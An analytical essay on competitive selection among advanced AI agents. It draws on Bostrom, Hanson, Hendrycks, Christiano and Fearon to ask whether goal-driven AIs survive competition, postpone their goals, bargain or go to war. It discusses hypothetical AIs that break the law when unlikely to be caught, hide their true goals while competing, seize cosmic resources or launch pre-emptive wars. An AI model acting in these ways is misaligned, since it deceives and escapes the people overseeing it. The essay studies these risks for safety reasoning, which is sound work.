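Bostrom's paper describes two scenarios in which much of what people value is lost. Both involve uploads, software copies of human minds that can duplicate themselves almost instantly. In the first scenario, uploads find it efficient to pay specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then to handle language, and eventually to make decisions about their lives. An upload that prefers to do its own thinking may enjoy it, but it is less efficient than its competitors, and they gradually displace it. The result could be a technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious.

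In the second scenario, the workers may still be conscious, but they do only repetitive, intense work to improve some measure of economic output. Humour, art, friendship and sport have disappeared because agents that spent time on them fell behind. These goals are much less extravagant than covering planets with paperclips, but anything an agent values for its own sake could put it at a disadvantage if a rival would spend the same time or materials on growth.

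Some activities that seem useless, however, help those who do them. A peacock's tail is a burden, but it shows peahens that the bird is healthy enough to bear it. A huge pile of paperclips might convince trading partners that its owner was rich, in which case the goal would be less of a disadvantage than it seemed. Bostrom doubts that such signals would preserve much. Many displays in nature depend on sexual selection, which uploads don't need if they copy themselves, and an auditor might be able to verify an agent's qualities more easily than the agent could display them. Even if wasteful displays survived, they might be less like music or poetry than like the Kwakiutl potlatch, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed their wealth.

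Bostrom is arguing against the confident view that evolution will keep producing things we value. He doesn't claim either scenario will happen, and he thinks we have no strong reason to assume or rule out that competition would lead to these outcomes by default.

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes a similar process in arms races, business, education and government. A competitor gains an advantage by sacrificing something it values, and the rest have to make the same sacrifice or fail. Once they all have, they have lost what they valued and none of them has an advantage. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, groups the essay with Bostrom's paper because in both, unconstrained evolutionary pressure leads to outcomes that are irrelevant or even hostile to moral value.

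### A frontier that leaves nothing to spare

The pressure could be especially strong if AIs or other agents spread through space and whoever reaches a place first can keep it. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models colonists who send "seeds" from one "oasis", such as a star system, to settle others. They choose how long to build up resources before launching, how fast the seeds travel, and how well to protect them. Hanson works out which choices would keep their descendants at the front of the expansion.

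Suppose that, on average, two of the seeds from each oasis survive to settle a new one. The colonists at the front then have a surplus. Some of them could launch earlier with fewer seeds, or send the seeds farther, and still leave enough descendants to continue. Those descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This can continue until there is no surplus left to exchange for speed. The front therefore moves at the speed

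$$w = \max \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{subject to} \quad G \geq 1$$

where $x$ is the distance a seed travels, $T$ is the time from one settlement to the next, and $G$ now stands for the expected number of seeds from an oasis that survive the journey. The maximum is over all the strategies available to the colonists. At the fastest sustainable speed $G$ is exactly 1, so on average only one of all the seeds from each oasis settles a new one.

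Colonists who spent resources on paperclips would have less to spend on speed than colonists who didn't. In the example with two lineages, the slower one kept growing, but at Hanson's frontier a slower lineage arrives after someone else has taken the oasis. He concludes that the colonists at the front would come to value mainly whatever keeps them there.

Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or mutate enough, that colonies are free to act on those values, that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, and that the process has gone on long enough. The result would not follow if colonisation began with one tightly controlled lineage, or if somebody could reserve distant stars in advance. Hanson wrote in an April 1998 mailing-list message that it wasn't clear how much mutation there would be among such colonists.

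Even if the assumptions hold, there may be room for other goals behind the front. Hanson compares the first wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves most of the thick trunks, because the colonists have no use for resources that support only slow growth. He says slower waves with quite different preferences might follow and use what it left. Wei Dai, another member of the mailing list, suggested that the pressure might apply only at the borders between regions and leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson replied in March 1998 that he doubted the interiors would stay untouched for very long, but that someone would have to work out a model to see.

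How far colonists travel on each journey also matters. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's model, in which colonists make many short trips, with long-range colonisation that takes only a few generations. Selection has far fewer opportunities to change the colonists' goals if most of them come directly from the original system or one of its first few colonies.

### Would this happen to AIs?

Hendrycks argues that similar selection could happen on Earth, as companies and armed forces adopt whichever AIs perform best. For example, one company might tell its AI not to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that looks profitable and safe. If it does better as a result, other companies have a reason to copy it, even if neither AI has any desire to spread.

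Hendrycks also applies this reasoning to the paperclip maximiser, which earlier writers had imagined taking over the world. He thinks it would not be very fit in an environment where other AIs lacked its senseless obsession. This follows if it uses resources to make paperclips while its rivals invest theirs, although it might avoid much of this disadvantage by postponing its goal.

The replicator equation works the same way whether variants are designed, as these AIs are, or arise from random mutation, as in nature. Careful design might prevent harmful new variants from appearing, but Bostrom points out that this doesn't help if the original population contains agents that care only about growth. He also doubts that designers could foresee everything that happens when agents learn, improve themselves or combine parts of their minds.

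Hendrycks adds that developers under competitive pressure select the AIs that keep them competitive, so he sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection. That conclusion seems hasty, because developers can also choose an AI for its safety or because the law requires it. Much of what we want to know is how often they can do so without falling behind. Hendrycks also says that anyone who expects selection to be weak has to argue that adaptation is slow, that the agents vary little, and that competition is mild, all at once, but one of these might be enough to make selection weak.

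There may be few different agents. If the population has only one goal, $x_i = 1$ and $f_i = \bar{f}$, so there is nothing to select between. This would be true even of a million copies of one AI, if they all had the same final goal. Hendrycks expects many different AIs, since capabilities will probably improve gradually and users will want systems that specialise in different jobs. But AIs with different skills could still have the same final goal, as might two AIs that an army uses for medicine and logistics.

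A small number of agents might also find it easier to coordinate. According to Hanson (2008), the mix of "personalities" among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. Biologists can often use selection to predict what organisms will do because genes, creatures and tribes coordinate only locally. Bostrom likewise doubts that war between more and less efficient agents must eliminate the less efficient ones. Unlike plants, they can form alliances, and some might strike favourable deals with the eventual winners.

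### Can rare goals survive?

So far the growth rates have not depended on how common each goal is. When they do, biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and it can preserve a mixture of goals. The Aggressive and Passive AIs described earlier are an example, because each type does better when the other is common.

Suppose that paperclip maximisers are unusually good at metalwork, and that others pay them more for it when there are fewer of them. Their growth rate might then be $9.5 + 0.6(1-x)$ percent, where $x$ is their share of all resources, while the growth-only lineage still grows at 10 percent. The rates are equal when $x$ is one sixth. If the paperclip lineage starts with half of the resources, its share falls to a sixth and stays there. But if the bonus were at most 0.4 percentage points, paperclip maximisers would grow at no more than 9.9 percent even when very rare, and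 their share would still fall towards zero. Rarity therefore protects a goal only if the growth gained from being rare can exceed the growth lost by pursuing the goal.

Even then, the benefit has to depend on the goal itself. If an AI that cares only about growth can learn metalwork equally well, it can take over that work without using resources to make paperclips. Hendrycks compares a varied population of AIs to a field sown with different kinds of seed, which a single disease is less likely to wipe out. This is a good reason to expect different designs and skills to survive together, but a weaker reason to expect different final goals to survive.

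### Is selection too slow?

Religious groups show that selection can act on human values quite quickly when differences in growth are large. Bostrom reports that the average woman among the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control, has nine children, and Tomasik mentions the Shakers, who forbade procreation. But Tomasik thinks such cases are exceptions and that evolutionary pressure on human values is fairly weak now.

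Assadi suggests that technology has been changing too fast for selection to catch up. A practice that is best with one technology may be a handicap with the next, so the most competitive practices don't have time to spread everywhere. In the two-lineage example, the gap between the growth rates would keep changing, and might change sign. If technological progress slowed or stopped, the same gap could last long enough for selection to catch up.

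Hendrycks answers the worry about speed by arguing that selection depends on the number of generations, not the number of years. AIs might go through several generations in minutes, so millions could pass within a human lifetime. New variants could therefore appear quickly, but a new generation does not automatically bring new resources. If AIs rewrote themselves every minute while the supply of computers doubled once a year, a goal's share of computing power could still change only as fast as new computers arrived or existing ones were reassigned. The share might change quickly if companies can replace one AI with another on the same machines, and much more slowly if each AI controls its own.

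Agents that foresee selection may respond before it takes effect. Bostrom notes that groups which expected more efficient rivals to overtake them might, long before that happened, cut back on the activities they valued. A paperclip maximiser that did this would today divert resources from making paperclips because of a replacement that might otherwise take thousands of years.

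## Can an agent compete now and pursue its goals later?

An AI that foresees its replacement could postpone its goal entirely instead of only cutting back on it. A paperclip maximiser could make no paperclips while the competition lasts, behaving exactly like an AI that cares only about growth, and then turn everything it has gained into paperclips. If the paperclip lineage described earlier did this, it would keep pace with the growth-only lineage and end with half of their combined resources, however long expansion lasted.

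Selection acts on what agents do, and an AI that postpones its goal until the competition ends acts the same as its fiercest competitor until then. If an agent can always postpone its goal, any goal, however extravagant, can survive competition among equals. The AI would still divert resources to competing, but it would survive with its goal unchanged.

### Carrying a goal without acting on it

The AI has to store its goal while it waits, which takes resources. For a self-replicating space probe, the amount looks tiny. Such a probe needs star maps, a library of technology and an AI to run it, which might take up many exabytes (billions of gigabytes). An instruction to start making paperclips once there is nothing left to settle might add a billionth to this. The data would be a small part of a probe that also carries fuel, engines and machinery. Suppose the instruction slows the probe by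 one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light years, it would fall a hundredth of a light year behind one without it. Random differences, such as the spacing of stars, would affect its progress far more.

Hanson's result about the frontier requires the race to last long enough for small differences in speed to matter, and the race may end too soon for a difference this small. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away from us, so probes can reach only those within some billions of light years. If probes could keep reaching unclaimed stars forever, even this handicap would eventually decide the race, because after a trillion trillion light years the slower probes would be a trillion light years behind.

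The AI also needs the race to end so that it can start on its goal. It should keep investing each unit of resources as long as that will eventually return more than one unit. If its resources could grow at 10 percent forever, an AI that wants paperclips would always do better by waiting, so it would never make any. In a finite universe, the return on investment falls as unclaimed resources run out. Burning a star system to speed up its expansion may be worthwhile when most galaxies are unclaimed, but the AI has no reason to burn the last star system.

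Few humans have the self-control to wait this long. An AI might find it easier, because it or its designers could make waiting part of its plans.

### Stealing a strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) gives a more general version of the argument that does not depend on probes or stars. Christiano supposes that AIs with goals unlike ours control 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. He hopes that at least 99 percent of the universe would then go to things humans like. This hope relies on the assumption that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it. If an AI gets rich by trading shares, for example, humans could have their own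 AI make the same trades and put the profits in a different account.

The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. If the second player had a strategy that was certain to win, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if playing second. An extra mark never hurts, so the first player would be certain to win too. The players can't both win, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof works only if both players have the same moves available and an extra move is never a disadvantage. It fails in chess, where being forced to move can lose the game.

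Christiano relies on a theorem from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* for conflicts among many agents. In a unit-sum game, the players' shares always add up to one. The game is symmetric if rearranging the players' actions rearranges their shares in the same way. Suppose 99 allies face one hostile player in a symmetric game. If each ally independently follows the hostile player's strategy, all 100 players can expect a hundredth each, which gives the allies 99 percent. More generally, if the allies can form $k$ groups as large as the hostile group, they can limit its expected share to $1/(k+1)$. They don't need to know in advance which resources will be valuable, or to coordinate better than their opponents.

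But the allies do need to know their opponents' strategy. Taylor considers this a major problem, because the best way to gain resources depends on facts such as where an agent is. The allies would have to copy the opponents' way of turning a situation into a plan, and it isn't obvious how to work that out from what the opponents do. Christiano replied to a similar worry in the comments on his post. He imagines an AI using whatever procedure its rival used to find a strategy, rather than watching the rival and imitating it.

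The theorem's guarantee also applies only to majorities. Taylor describes a symmetric game in which everybody chooses an action and only those who choose the most popular one share the prize. If 51 of our 101 AIs secretly agreed on one action out of a million, the other 50 would have to guess it and would almost always get nothing. The paperclip AI can expect 1/101 of the total if all the AIs act separately and use the same strategy, but not if its rivals combine. Even if it knew exactly what the 51 were doing, it would be too small to do the same. Even 1/101 of the total would be a large concession for an AI that wanted to turn the whole universe into paperclips.

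### What markets select for

A theorem from economics supports the idea that a final goal need not be a handicap. Alvaro Sandroni (2000) and Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2006) studied which traders survive in a market in the long run. In complete markets with bounded total resources, survival depends on how patient the traders are and how accurate their beliefs are, but not on their attitude to risk.

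A market is complete if people can trade promises to deliver goods at any date and in any event. Suppose trader $i$ gets value $u_i(c)$ from consuming an amount $c$, multiplies that value by $\beta_i$ for each period of delay, and assigns probability $p_i$ to a particular course of events up to time $t$. Once two traders have made every trade that benefits both, the ratio

$$\frac{\beta_1^t\,p_1\,u_1'(c_1)}{\beta_2^t\,p_2\,u_2'(c_2)}$$

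is the same at every date and in every event, where $u_i'(c_i)$ is the value to trader $i$ of a little extra consumption. If it differed between two dates, both traders could gain by swapping consumption at one for consumption at the other.

Now suppose the traders have the same beliefs but the first is more patient. Then $\beta_1^t/\beta_2^t$ grows without limit, so $u_1'(c_1)/u_2'(c_2)$ has to shrink towards zero to keep the whole ratio constant. The first trader can't consume more than the bounded total, so $u_1'(c_1)$ can't fall to zero and $u_2'(c_2)$ has to rise without limit. On the usual assumption that extra consumption becomes infinitely valuable to someone with almost nothing, the second trader's consumption approaches zero. The shape of $u_i$, which determines a trader's attitude to risk, affects how quickly this happens but not which trader it happens to.

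For example, if both traders have logarithmic utility and their values of $\beta$ are 0.99 and 0.98, the more patient trader's consumption grows by about 1 percent a period relative to the other's. After 1,000 periods, the ratio of their consumption has risen by a factor of more than 25,000. Mistaken beliefs have a similar effect. A trader who always bets as if a fair coin lands heads 60 percent of the time falls behind an accurate trader by about 2 percent per toss on average.

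The result doesn't depend on what the traders buy. An AI that spends its income on paperclips and one that spends it on staples will both survive if they are equally patient and accurate. This suggests that having a goal isn't a handicap unless the AI is in a hurry to achieve it.

The theorem's conditions are demanding, however. Someone has to enforce promises about every future event, and AIs of similar power may have no such enforcer. The theorem also assumes that nobody can take another's property by force. If total resources grew forever, $u_1'(c_1)$ could fall to zero, and attitudes to risk could then affect who survives. If traders can't exchange some of the promises, a trader with false beliefs may win, for instance by overestimating the return on saving and so saving more. Finally, traders must keep the same preferences forever, but an AI may have to pass its wealth to successors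 that could want something else.

### Advantages that rivals cannot copy

Christiano lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. In a comment on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden sorts nine of them into three groups: some goals make it easier to gather influence, some conflicts are not zero-sum, and some agents want things besides long-term influence.

Simple, explicit goals may help an agent gain influence, because people can more easily build AIs to pursue goals they can check, and agents with such goals can more easily write down a compromise. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser could agree on exact weights for their two products. Humans who don't yet know what they want would need a way to govern shared resources until they found out. Christiano thinks they could manage reasonably well, for instance by dividing what they gain or holding a lottery for control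 of it. A failure to govern shared resources might not hurt a paperclip maximiser at all, but it could hurt an AI with a complicated goal.

Threats are harder to copy when one side's gain isn't always the other's loss. Christiano imagines a world where 99 percent of agents hold one set of values and 1 percent hold another. The small group might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the large group would have no equivalent threat. He has no strong view on how serious this problem is, but can imagine it being a big deal.

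Two equally capable AIs can face the same problem. Suppose one wants to preserve forests, while the other wants paperclips but would leave most of the forests standing. The forest AI values its own victory at 10, its rival's victory at 7, and the destruction of everything at 0. The paperclip AI values its own victory at 10 and any other outcome at 0. Either can attack, with a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of destroying everything. If neither attacks, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

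The forest AI has the same weapons as the paperclip AI but more to lose from using them. If the forest AI waits, the paperclip AI will attack, because attacking is worth 6 to it and waiting is worth 5. The forest AI can therefore expect 4.2 if it waits, 6 if it attacks first, and 7 if it surrenders, so it surrenders.

Agents that care about things besides the long-term future also have less to invest. If humans control 99 percent of resources but spend only a tenth of them on the long-term future, an AI with 1 percent that spends everything on it could end up with about 10 percent of the influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, which the majority might reverse by taxing savers. Wei Dai objected that this was too glib, since a one-time loss could still be much of the universe's potential value. The loss is also one-time only if the humans set aside a fixed part of their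 resources and reinvest all the proceeds. If they kept consuming some of each year's growth, they would fall further behind every year, like the paperclip lineage.

Moral constraints cause a similar difficulty. An AI that refuses to lie or cause suffering can't copy a strategy that requires either, and a rival that doesn't check whether a strategy is acceptable can act sooner. Wei Dai suggested that a rival might choose a strategy involving suffering so that others couldn't copy it. Christiano was unsure whether this was possible.

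An AI that needs to protect something fragile is also at a disadvantage. If it protects humans, for example, a rival could threaten them with a plague or destroy the ecosystems they depend on. But an AI that doesn't need to protect humans could be the more vulnerable one, since machines depend on complicated infrastructure. If an AI's goal is to do whatever a particular person wants, a rival could change what the AI works toward just by persuading that person, without the AI ever rewriting its goal.

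Human-directed AIs face another problem that a paperclip maximiser does not. Wei Dai argued that an AI that defers to people's wishes about what to do next may be unable to match a rival that makes superhuman long-term plans. He compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI, where a player may know that the opponent is getting into better positions but can do nothing about it except hand every decision to an AI that plays to win. Christiano answered that the user could ask for control of useful resources without choosing the plan. If the user expected rivals' resources to be more useful, an AI serving the user well would pursue those resources too. His answer seems convincing only if the AI can plan freely and still leave the user in control, and building such an AI is a large part of the alignment problem.

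Christiano concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to act on. However, he is thinking of a large coalition of humans, and he points out that such a coalition could stop a minority instead of copying it, which one AI among a hundred peers couldn't do.

### Agents that value growth itself

A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser can waste a lot of resources racing each other, but both would prefer to waste less. An AI that values expansion for its own sake might willingly burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. The paperclip maximiser can do the same, but it would destroy material it wanted to make into paperclips.

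Suppose two AIs each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second galaxy of the same size. They burn resources to get there, and divide the second galaxy in proportion to how much each has burned. If the paperclip AI burns $c$ and its rival burns $d$, the paperclip AI ends up with

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-c\right)+\frac{c}{c+d}$$

If the rival wants staples, each agent does best by burning a quarter of a galaxy when the other does the same. Each then gets half of the second galaxy and finishes with 0.75 galaxies. If they had burned nothing and split the second galaxy equally, each would have finished with a whole galaxy, so both have a reason to seek an agreement.

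Now suppose the rival cares only about reaching as much of the second galaxy as possible, so it burns its entire half of the first. The paperclip AI's best response is to burn about 0.21 galaxies, which wins it only 29 percent of the second galaxy and leaves it with 0.59 galaxies in total. It could copy the rival and burn its entire half too, but then it would win half of the second galaxy and finish with only 0.5 galaxies, which means fewer paperclips.

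This changes if the second galaxy gives access to others. If that makes winning it worth at least twice as much as the first, the paperclip AI also does best by burning everything. It can therefore match its rival while much remains to be won, and falls behind only near the end. That last part could still matter a lot, because the outer tenth of a sphere's radius contains 27 percent of its volume.

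How much an AI gains by burning resources also depends on physics. Increasing a probe's speed from 99 to 99.9 percent of the speed of light makes it less than 1 percent faster but requires about three and a half times as much kinetic energy. If burning a small part of the AI's resources provides nearly all the benefit, burning the rest gains little, although using the rest to send more ships might still help.

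An agreement would help only with the staple maximiser. The AI that values growth has no reason to match the paperclip AI's restraint, because it prefers the wasteful outcome. Somebody would have to stop such an AI from being built, or from growing strong enough to win. That would require a sufficiently powerful agent or alliance, so relative capability matters here too.

An AI that valued power or growth a little for its own sake, alongside its other goals, could gain some of the advantage of an AI that wanted nothing but expansion. Few people would deliberately create an AI that wanted only to expand, but selection could favour small steps in that direction even if nobody did.

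### Who checks the successors?

A patient AI also has to pass its goal intact to every successor. It might redesign itself many times during a long race, and each new version could turn out to have a different goal, so it has to check what the successor values before handing over its resources. An AI that would accept any successor becoming powerful, whatever its goal, can skip this check and move sooner. If the patient AI skips the check too, it risks losing its goal.

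Suppose that building a successor takes ten days and doubles an AI lineage's resources, and that checking the successor's values takes one more day. After 1,100 days, a lineage that skips the checks has doubled its resources 110 times and a careful one 100 times, so the first has 1,024 times the resources of the second. But if the careful lineage could spend the first ten days finding a way to make all later checks instant, it would only be one doubling behind and would keep a third of their combined resources.

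We have good reason to expect that checking successors will eventually take few resources. A superintelligent AI might work out once how to give a mind a particular goal, then apply the method to every successor. If the AI kept its goal in a separate component, it could copy that component and improve everything else. Checking would use a trivial amount of energy compared with the energy of a star, while the maker could lose everything if a successor turned against it.

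On the other hand, a neural network may not have a separate component for its goal. A network that wanted paperclips might not know which of its billions of settings made it want them. The successors would also become harder to understand as the AIs checking them improved. A superintelligence could probably check a mind of human ability in minutes, but it might struggle with a successor more capable than itself. If the difficulty of checking rises with the AI's ability, greater absolute capability will not remove the effort of checking.

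Even a very reliable check of each successor's goal might not be enough. If one in a thousand gets through with a different goal, a lineage has only a 37 percent chance of keeping the original through 1,000 successors. Each failure also adds a new goal to the population for selection to act on.

Similar problems arise when an AI sends copies of itself far away or exposes itself to new ideas. Some countries gained a great deal of influence by founding colonies that later broke away. A religious person may avoid books that could weaken their faith, and learn less as a result. An agent that doesn't mind changing can expand and explore more freely than one that guards its values closely.

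But selection would not favour an AI that never checks its successors, because it may produce one that has no interest in growing, or one that insists on checks. Agents that make more faithful copies will also have more descendants like themselves. These opposing pressures suggest that competition favours some checking, though perhaps less than a devoted paperclip maximiser would want. Speed probably matters most when there are unclaimed resources or new designs to exploit. New designs are also the hardest to check, so a goal may be most at risk early in the race.

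### What postponement requires

Postponement can turn revision or replacement into diversion, but only if several conditions hold:

- The race ends while there are still resources to use, and the AI can keep its share without spending all of it on defence.
- The AI is as patient as its rivals and predicts the future as accurately.
- Its goal can wait.
- It can use its rivals' best methods without defeating its own purpose, and has no more to lose from threats than they do.
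- Checking successors is reliable and costs little, or requires only a one-off delay.

An AI can put off making paperclips while it competes, but if it puts off saving forests, they may be gone by the time it tries. Wei Dai suggested that an agent may also have to make some important decisions before it has done much thinking, because what it learns could weaken its bargaining position. Finnveden replied that most of what an AI would learn during a race, such as how to cool its computers better, should not affect those decisions.

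Waiting to pursue its goals also does little to help an AI if its rivals can read those goals. A patient paperclip maximiser could grow as fast as its rivals and still have to change its goal before they would trust it enough to make deals with it.

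## Can rivals agree to stop competing?

An AI that postpones its goal still spends resources on keeping up with its rivals. If the AIs can roughly predict how their contest would end, they could divide the prize that way now and save the resources they would have spent competing.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon made the same point about states. Imagine two players who can share \$100 if they agree on a split, or pay \$20 each for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth \$30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them at least \$31. So to explain a war between rational states, we have to show what kept them from finding a deal that both preferred, not just that each had something to gain by fighting.

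Such a deal is a concession: the paperclip maximiser accepts part of the matter because a war would leave it with less.

### Dividing one unit

Suppose two AIs compete for one unit of resources. If they fight, each wins with a probability proportional to its power, and the fight destroys 20 percent of the unit. If one is three times as powerful as the other, the stronger AI can expect $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.60$ from fighting and the weaker one $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.20$. Both would rather accept any peaceful split that gives the stronger AI between 0.60 and 0.80 than fight.

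The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed, picks one point in that range. It is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. If the stronger AI receives $x$, the product is

$$(x - 0.60)\,(0.80 - x)$$

which is largest at $x = 0.70$. The AIs therefore settle on 0.70 and 0.30, and each gets its fighting value plus half of the 0.20 that they save.

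| Powers | Destroyed by fighting | Expected from fighting | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 20% | 0.60 and 0.20 | 0.70 and 0.30 |
| 3,000 to 1,000 | 20% | 0.60 and 0.20 | 0.70 and 0.30 |
| 99 to 1 | 20% | 0.792 and 0.008 | 0.892 and 0.108 |
| 99 to 1 | 1% | 0.980 and 0.010 | 0.985 and 0.015 |

Multiplying both powers by a thousand changes nothing, as long as fighting still destroys the same fraction. But relative power isn't the only thing that matters. If the weaker AI has a fraction $q$ of the total power and fighting destroys a fraction $d$, the weaker AI gets

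$$q(1-d) + \frac{d}{2}$$

The second term doesn't depend on the AI's power. At 99 to 1, if war would be destructive, almost all of the weaker AI's share comes from what the war would ruin. It would therefore have a reason to build weapons that cause destruction but don't help it win. Raising $d$ from 1 to 20 percent would increase its share from about 0.015 to 0.108, so it could spend up to 0.09 units on such weapons and still gain.

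This depends on the AIs sharing the savings equally, as the Nash solution assumes. In one of Fearon's models, one state takes what it wants, and the other must either accept this or go to war. With full information, the first state takes as much as the second will accept without fighting. A stronger AI that could do this would keep all the savings. If a war would destroy 20 percent, it would take a share of 0.80 at 3 to 1 and 0.992 at 99 to 1. The weaker AI would get only its fighting value, $q(1-d)$, so making war more destructive would reduce its share.

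### Gains besides peace

Agents whose goals aren't completely opposed can gain more from compromise than the damage they avoid. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a race to control the first human-level AI between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end suffering in the wild even if that means eliminating most habitats. Each side has an even chance of winning and imposing its values. If complete victory is worth 100 and defeat nothing, the race is worth 50 to each. But the welfarists might agree to remove only 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with insects that the ecologists hardly care about. Both sides might value this compromise at about 60.

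The more powerful side still gets more from a compromise. When the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning, racing gives them an expected value of 80 and the welfarists 20. Tomasik's version of the Nash bargaining solution raises these to about 88 and 34.

A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser have much less to trade. Tomasik acknowledges in a footnote that if their goals are mutually exclusive and they are indifferent to risk, a guaranteed two thirds of the universe is worth no more to the stronger one than a two-thirds chance of all of it. A deal then benefits them only by avoiding waste. They would have more to trade if paperclips could fit inside staples, because the staple maximiser could offer to include some in return for a larger share.

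Some agents would rather gamble than split. Tomasik's example is an agent that values a happy brain by the square of its size. Half the available matter $M$ is worth $M^2/4$ to it, while an even chance of getting all of it is worth $M^2/2$. Even if war destroyed 20 percent of the matter, fighting would be worth $0.5 \times (0.8M)^2 = 0.32M^2$, which is more than an equal split. But two such agents would do better to toss a coin for all the matter, because this is the same gamble without the damage. It would be hard, though, to get the loser to hand over its half.

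A settlement works only among parties that dislike the waste of competing, so it doesn't help with an AI that values expansion or combat for its own sake.

### Hidden strength

Fearon's first explanation for why bargaining fails is that each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. If both players in the \$100 example were sure they would win, each would value fighting at \$80, and no split could satisfy both. They could correct their estimates by sharing what they know, but each would like to appear stronger than it is.

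Suppose two AIs are equally likely to win a war over a prize worth 1, and the first would lose 0.10 in damage. The second would lose 0.05 if it is well protected or 0.30 if it is fragile, and the first AI thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its rival is fragile. If the first AI demands 0.55 of the prize, its rival will accept either way. If it demands 0.80, a fragile rival will accept and a protected one will fight, which leaves the first AI with an average of 0.40 after damage. The larger demand is therefore worth $0.7 \times 0.80 + 0.3 \times 0.40 = 0.68$ on average, so the first AI makes it and accepts a 30 percent risk of war. The rival can't prevent this by announcing that it is protected, since it would make the same announcement if it were fragile.

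In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even. Fearon attributes much of the disagreement to Japan's better knowledge of both armies. Japan was willing to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. But the Russians had no reason to believe its claims about its own forces, and revealing its war plans would have reduced its chance of winning.

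Advanced AIs might overcome both of Japan's problems. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on negotiation between AIs, suggests that they could inspect each other's weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. An inspection program that both sides trusted could report the odds of victory without revealing the war plans. Once strong AIs could prove their strength, rivals would infer that those that stayed silent were weak, as with the honest owner of the castle.

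The essay concedes that weights don't show by themselves how a model will behave, and that every means of verification needs verifying. It argues that verification need not be perfect, because the parties may accept some uncertainty when the alternative is much worse than a deal. This is plausible if war would destroy a fifth of everything, but if it would destroy only one percent, a small doubt about the other side's strength could outweigh the benefit of avoiding war. Reading an AI's weights also may not reveal weapons it has hidden, for example in an asteroid.

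Better reasoning could help even without inspections. Rational leaders should take an opponent's firmness in a crisis as evidence that their own side is less likely to win, but Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had done so. He suspected that errors in reasoning might cause more disagreements about military strength than secrets do. AIs that reason better might make fewer of these errors, unless their wars are also harder to predict.

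### Promises that stop paying

Rivals that know everything about each other may still fight if they can't bind themselves to a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. A reputation for cooperating doesn't help, because the victim of a successful attack has no chance to respond.

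A large enough advantage from striking first can make every peaceful split unstable. Suppose two equal AIs are competing for a prize worth 1, and a war would destroy 20 percent of it. If the attacker wins 70 percent of the time, attacking first is worth 0.56 to either AI. No split can give both AIs that much, so at least one would gain by attacking. If the attacker wins only 55 percent of the time, attacking is worth 0.44, and an equal split is safe. An equal split remains safe until the attacker's chance of winning exceeds 62.5 percent. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to cause wars between states by themselves, but they make other causes of war more dangerous by reducing the number of stable deals.

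Changes in relative power create another commitment problem. Suppose the powers of two AIs are 3 to 1 today, but the weaker one is about to open a factory that will reverse the ratio. The stronger AI can attack now and expect 0.60 of all future resources. If it waits, it will have to settle for about 0.30. The rising AI would willingly promise its rival 0.70 forever, since a war now would leave it with only 0.20. But once the factory is running, it can demand 0.70 for itself, and nothing can force it to keep its promise. The stronger AI therefore attacks, unless the rising AI can hand over enough before the factory opens. As Fearon puts it, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later more than it fears an attack.

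This could be a particular problem for AIs, because their relative power might change within days if one of them found a way to improve itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's account to rivalry over advanced AI and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

The rising AI could avoid the attack by giving away some of what is making it stronger. Fearon finds a precedent in European diplomacy, where a state that gained territory was expected to let the others make compensating gains. AIs may find this easier than states did, because an AI can copy a design or a skill and send it to its rival. It could also give the rival part of the factory.

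However, concessions can change the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to extract more. If the paperclip maximiser gives up Mars, it loses a base as well as raw material. Fearon notes that this problem leads to war only if the smallest possible transfer causes a sudden jump in military strength. If the AIs can trade Mars a little at a time, they can adjust the balance as they go.

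Fearon's last explanation is that some goods can't be divided, such as a throne claimed by two princes. He finds this less convincing, because the parties can usually compensate each other with something else, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. This fits the case of the agents that would rather gamble, because a lottery gives each side its chance of winning without a war, but only if the loser accepts the result. So AIs that could make binding promises would remove two of Fearon's three causes.

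### Building a sheriff

AIs might be able to build what states lack, an enforcer for their agreements. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to preserve detailed specifications of values almost perfectly, and to build institutions that would competently pursue them for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Those values could be the terms of a treaty. For example, a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser could jointly build a third AI whose only final goal was to keep the division at 70 to 30, then give it control of their weapons.

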